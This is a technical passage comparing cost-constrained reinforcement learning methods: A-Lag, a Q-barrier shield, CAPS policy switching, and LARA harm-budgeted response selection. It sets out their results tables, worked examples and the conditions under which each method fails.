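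### Results in five environments

Kwon and colleagues compared A-Lag with Safe AD, the same kind of distilled policy without a cost head. They ran each test task 15 times with different budgets and averaged the results over three training seeds. They also ran A-Lag with λ held at zero to isolate the multiplier's effect. Each cell lists results for Safe AD, A-Lag at λ = 0, and A-Lag with λ updated as usual, in that order. The violation rate is the share of episodes that exceed the budget, and the excess cost is the average amount over budget, counting episodes within budget as zero.

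| Environment | Final return | Cost | Violation rate | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 0.894 / 0.877 / 0.832 | 3.85 / 3.64 / 3.45 | 0.229 / 0.209 / 0.180 | 0.60 / 0.54 / 0.39 |
| PointGoal | 0.173 / 0.156 / 0.164 | 10.04 / 10.20 / 9.69 | 0.139 / 0.139 / 0.137 | 4.20 / 4.24 / 3.88 |
| CarGoal | 0.489 / 0.506 / 0.461 | 14.77 / 14.28 / 11.80 | 0.207 / 0.201 / 0.164 | 5.84 / 5.72 / 3.99 |
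| HalfCheetah | 206.7 / 220.9 / 218.5 | 3.70 / 3.89 / 3.59 | 0.123 / 0.182 / 0.158 | 2.46 / 2.20 / 1.99 |
| Ant | 350.9 / 289.0 / 286.4 | 5.55 / 3.54 / 4.08 | 0.356 / 0.210 / 0.184 | 2.17 / 1.56 / 2.23 |

A-Lag had a lower average cost than Safe AD in all five environments and a lower return in four. The differences in cost were small in PointGoal and HalfCheetah, where the 95% intervals over test tasks included zero. A-Lag did not have both a higher return and a lower violation rate in any environment.

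Not all of the difference comes from the multiplier. At λ = 0, A-Lag learns its policy with the same objective as Safe AD, so differences between the two can come from chance variation in training. In Ant, the cost was already down to 3.54 at λ = 0, and the multiplier raised it to 4.08. The clearest benefit was in CarGoal, where the multiplier reduced the cost from 14.28 to 11.80 but also reduced the success rate from 51% to 46%.

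The benefit also depends on the training data. Kwon and colleagues repeated the comparison with half as many histories and five different mixtures of strong and weak experts. A-Lag had the lower cost in 16 of 25 combinations. In Ant, with only weak experts in the data, A-Lag's cost was 18.95 and Safe AD's was 6.15. Without a run at λ = 0 for that mixture, it is unclear whether the multiplier or the separately trained policy caused the difference.

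Kwon and colleagues also tested constant multipliers chosen on the training tasks. The adaptive multiplier gave lower average cost and lower excess cost in every environment except Ant. But it was often larger than the constant one, so the comparison doesn't show how much the adaptation contributed.

### Violation rate and excess cost

In Ant, the multiplier made violations rarer but the excess cost higher. Both can happen at once because

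excess cost = violation rate × average overshoot,

where the overshoot is the amount by which a violating episode exceeds its budget. Dividing the excess cost by the violation rate gives the overshoot:

| Environment and method | Violation rate | Average overshoot | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, Safe AD | 35.6% | 6.1 | 2.17 |
| Ant, A-Lag at λ = 0 | 21.0% | 7.4 | 1.56 |
| Ant, A-Lag | 18.4% | 12.1 | 2.23 |
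| HalfCheetah, Safe AD | 12.3% | 20.0 | 2.46 |
| HalfCheetah, A-Lag | 15.8% | 12.6 | 1.99 |

A-Lag has the lower violation rate in Ant, and Safe AD has the lower rate in HalfCheetah. The rankings reverse for excess cost, where A-Lag is slightly worse in Ant and better in HalfCheetah. The violation rate matters more if any overrun is a failure, as when a battery runs flat, while excess cost is the better measure if damage grows with every unit of cost.

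The cause of the larger overshoots in Ant is unknown. Unfamiliar histories could produce them, as could a cost head that looks only one step ahead, and no experiment separates the two explanations. The overshoots could also be due to chance, because most of the increase in average cost came from a single trained network. The multiplier changed the average cost by −0.06, +0.22 and +1.45 in the three seeds.

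### The latent Q-barrier shield

In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon and colleagues describe a correction that considers future cost and penalises an action only if that cost exceeds the remaining budget. They train four networks to estimate the total cost still to come after an action and use the highest estimate, Q̂. The soft version of the shield gives each action the weight

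π(a) · exp(−max{0, Q̂(a) − B}),

where B is the remaining budget. Suppose a policy is equally likely to take any of three actions, with estimated future costs of 1, 2.5 and 6. With a budget of 3, the shield leaves the first two actions at 49% each and reduces the third to 2%. A plain penalty on future cost, exp(−Q̂(a)), would give 81%, 18% and less than 1% whatever the budget, so the agent would avoid costs that it could afford. Once the budget reaches zero, the two formulas are the same.

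The hard version removes every action whose estimated cost exceeds the budget. If no actions remain, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimated cost. When actions are continuous, both versions choose among eight samples from the policy. In practice, Kwon and colleagues multiply the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5 before comparing it with the estimates, so the shield also accepts actions estimated to go somewhat over budget.

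They prove a limited guarantee about an action's margin, B − Q̂(a). After the agent takes an action, the best margin available at the next step is at least that action's margin minus two errors. The first is the amount by which the cost estimate falls short of the step's actual cost plus the estimated cost after it. The second comes from mispredicting the next state. These errors add up over an episode. If they total 0.05 per step, the bound allows an excess cost of 10 in a 200-step episode, even if the agent always takes the action with the lowest estimated cost. The budgets for the running robots were only 0 to 5.

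Kwon and colleagues added the soft shield to SCARED, the budget-conditioned policy from the previous section. In DarkRoom, the average return rose from 0.62 to 0.90 and the cost fell from 1.66 to 0.87. In Ant, the return rose from 248 to 324 and the cost fell from 1.34 to 0.34. In PointGoal and CarGoal, the cost was higher than SCARED's at first but fell below it by the third episode in PointGoal and the second in CarGoal. In HalfCheetah, the cost fell from 1.84 to 0.35, but the return also fell, from 253 to 154.

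Part of the improvement comes from extra training that taught the network to predict what would happen next. In DarkRoom, a version with this training but no shield had a return of 0.81 and a cost of 2.00. The training therefore accounts for most of the gain in return, but only the version with the shield had a lower cost than SCARED.

### A growing penalty outside the network

In an appendix to the shielding paper, Kwon and colleagues came close to testing what happens when an operator keeps raising a penalty on a fixed policy. They multiplied the exponent in each formula by a factor β. They trained one DarkRoom model with the plain cost penalty and another with the budget-dependent barrier, both at β = 1, and then varied β without retraining.

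| β | Return with penalty | Return with barrier | Cost with penalty | Cost with barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 2.04 | 1.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 1.97 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1.83 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 1.63 | 1.49 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 1.38 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Cost fell with each increase in β for both rules, including at ten times the training value, but return fell too. Going from β = 0.1 to β = 10 cut the cost by 58% with the plain penalty and 48% with the barrier, while the return fell by 80% and 72%. In this environment, a large penalty outside the network made the agent less useful but not less safe. The result comes from one grid world with few actions, where the shield can score every action, and the table gives average costs but not violation rates.

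### When every candidate is too costly

A shield can only choose among the actions the policy proposes. If the budget is 3 and the candidates have estimated costs of 6, 7 and 8, the soft shield chooses them with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. A larger β would make it choose the first action almost every time, but that action's estimated cost would still be twice the budget.

Kwon and colleagues found that in PointGoal, CarGoal and Ant, at least one of the eight candidates passed the test in more than 97% of decisions made before the budget ran out. In HalfCheetah the figure was 79%, whether they drew 8 candidates or 16. Drawing more candidates from the same policy adds little if the policy rarely proposes anything different.

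The estimates may also be the problem. In HalfCheetah, the agent took an action with a negative margin in 22.5% of decisions made before the budget ran out, yet its average cost was very low, which suggests that many estimates were too high. HalfCheetah also had the largest errors in predicting the next state. The hard shield gave both a higher return and a higher cost there than the soft one, so strict filtering isn't necessarily safer when the estimates are poor.

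The shield doesn't protect the policy from unfamiliar histories either. Kwon and colleagues trained the PointGoal and CarGoal policies on sequences of about 20 episodes and then ran them for 100. In PointGoal, the success rate fell from 64% in episode 20 to 34% in episode 100, and the cost rose from 1.7 to 11.5. In CarGoal, the success rate fell from 91% to 4% by episode 50. The program discarded the oldest steps, so the network never received more at once than in training. Limiting the length of the history was therefore not enough to keep it familiar.

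### CAPS: switching between trained policies

In *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024) train several policies on a fixed dataset and choose between their actions at every step, so if one policy doesn't propose a safe action, another might. One policy maximises reward and ignores cost, and another minimises cost and ignores reward. Any further policies maximise Q_r − λ_kQ_c, each with a different fixed weight λ_k. All the policies share most of one network and use the same value functions, Q_r and Q_c, so extra policies add little training time.

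At each step, their method, CAPS, collects one proposed action from each policy. It keeps those that satisfy

cost so far + Q_c(s, a) ≤ budget,

and takes the one with the highest Q_r. If none qualifies, it takes the action with the lowest Q_c. FB-safe also switches between policies according to an estimate of future cost, but in CAPS Q_c estimates the cost if the agent takes the action and then behaves as cautiously as possible. An action therefore qualifies if the cautious policy could still finish the episode within budget. The operator changes only the budget, and no policy receives it as input.

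Suppose the delivery robot's budget is 1 and it can leave the puddle after the first wet tile. Entering that tile has a Q_c of 1, so the action qualifies, and the robot takes it because it expects more reward from the direct route. A second wet tile would bring the total to 2, so the robot then takes a detour. It stays within budget, but it could have stayed dry by starting the detour earlier. CAPS checks whether the agent can still be safe after an action, but it doesn't account for the reward the agent will lose when it has to switch.

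Chemingui and colleagues prove that, with an exact Q_c and an achievable budget, the expected cost from the start is at most the budget plus Tε. T is the number of steps, and ε is the most that the lowest achievable cost can differ between states that the same action can lead to. With 1,000 steps and ε = 0.01, the bound is 10 above the budget. If each action can lead to only one state, ε is 0 and the bound equals the budget.

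The tests of CAPS used two policies, one for reward and one for cost, on 38 tasks. The table shows the number of tasks on which the average cost stayed within the limit, for CAPS with each of two underlying algorithms and for the constrained decision transformer. The higher limit in each pair applies to the harder group of tasks.

| Cost limits | CAPS with IQL | CAPS with SAC+BC | Constrained decision transformer |
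|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 10 | 18 | 15 | 11 |
| 10 and 20 | 28 | 24 | 16 |
| 20 and 40 | 33 | 32 | 20 |
| 40 and 80 | 33 | 35 | 25 |

CAPS did better than the transformer at every limit, but at the tightest limits it was safe on fewer than half of the tasks. Tight limits leave less room for errors in Q_c and require a cautious policy that incurs very little cost. On one car-navigation task with SAC+BC, the cautious policy's cost was near 0 when it was trained separately and about 20 when it shared a network with the reward policy. Sharing also made its reward much higher, but a cost of 20 is too high for a fallback policy when the limit is 10.

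Adding policies with intermediate weights helped when the number rose from two to four, but eight did little better than four. Chemingui and colleagues also tried separately estimating the cost of continuing with each policy. Those estimates often exceeded the limit, so the agent kept falling back on the action with the lowest estimated cost and earned little reward. The researchers suspect errors in the estimates, which matter more for cost than for reward because the filter compares cost with an absolute limit.

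### LARA: choosing among a language model's responses

The same arithmetic applies when a program selects text from a language model whose parameters are fixed. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) scores each response with r − λc, where r is one model's estimate of how helpful the response is and c is another model's estimate of how harmful it is. In the simplest use, the language model writes several complete responses and the program picks the one with the highest score. If one response has r = 5 and c = 2 and another has r = 3 and c = 0, the program picks the first if λ is below 1 and the second if λ is above 1.

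Chittepu and colleagues' method, LARA, sets λ from a harm budget, using sample responses to a small set of prompts. The ideal distribution reweights the language model's probabilities by exp((r − λc)/β), where β controls how closely it follows the original model. They prove that expected harm under this distribution never rises as λ increases, so a binary search can find the λ that just meets the budget. The proof relies on a variance, as in A-Lag. This interpretation of λ applies when the program chooses among complete responses, but λ is only a heuristic if the program uses the score to choose one token at a time. They also warn that the calibrated λ may not suit prompts unlike those in the calibration set.

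### What each method needs

| Method | What it must predict | What else it needs | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lag | Cost of the next step | A less costly action that the policy already takes sometimes | Dangers more than one step ahead |
| Q-barrier shield | Total cost still to come | At least one candidate action within budget | Errors that add up over an episode |
| CAPS | Total cost under the most cautious behaviour | Several policies, including a reliably cautious one | Very tight budgets |
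| LARA | Harm of a complete response | An acceptable response among the samples | Prompts unlike the calibration set |

A-Lag is the simplest method to add to an existing policy, because the cost head can learn from recorded steps without changing the rest of the network. It suits dangers the agent can still avoid at the last moment. If avoiding an accident requires an earlier decision, as with the passage that leads to the puddle, the operator needs an estimate of total future cost, which is harder to learn from the same data. CAPS needs more preparation, but it can propose cautious actions that a policy trained for reward would almost never take.

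Before raising the penalty in any of these methods, an operator can compare predicted costs with measured costs and count how often no candidate is acceptable. If the predictions are accurate but one decision in five has no acceptable candidate, a larger penalty can at best make the agent choose the lowest-cost candidate in those cases. The agent then needs a different policy or a way to stop.
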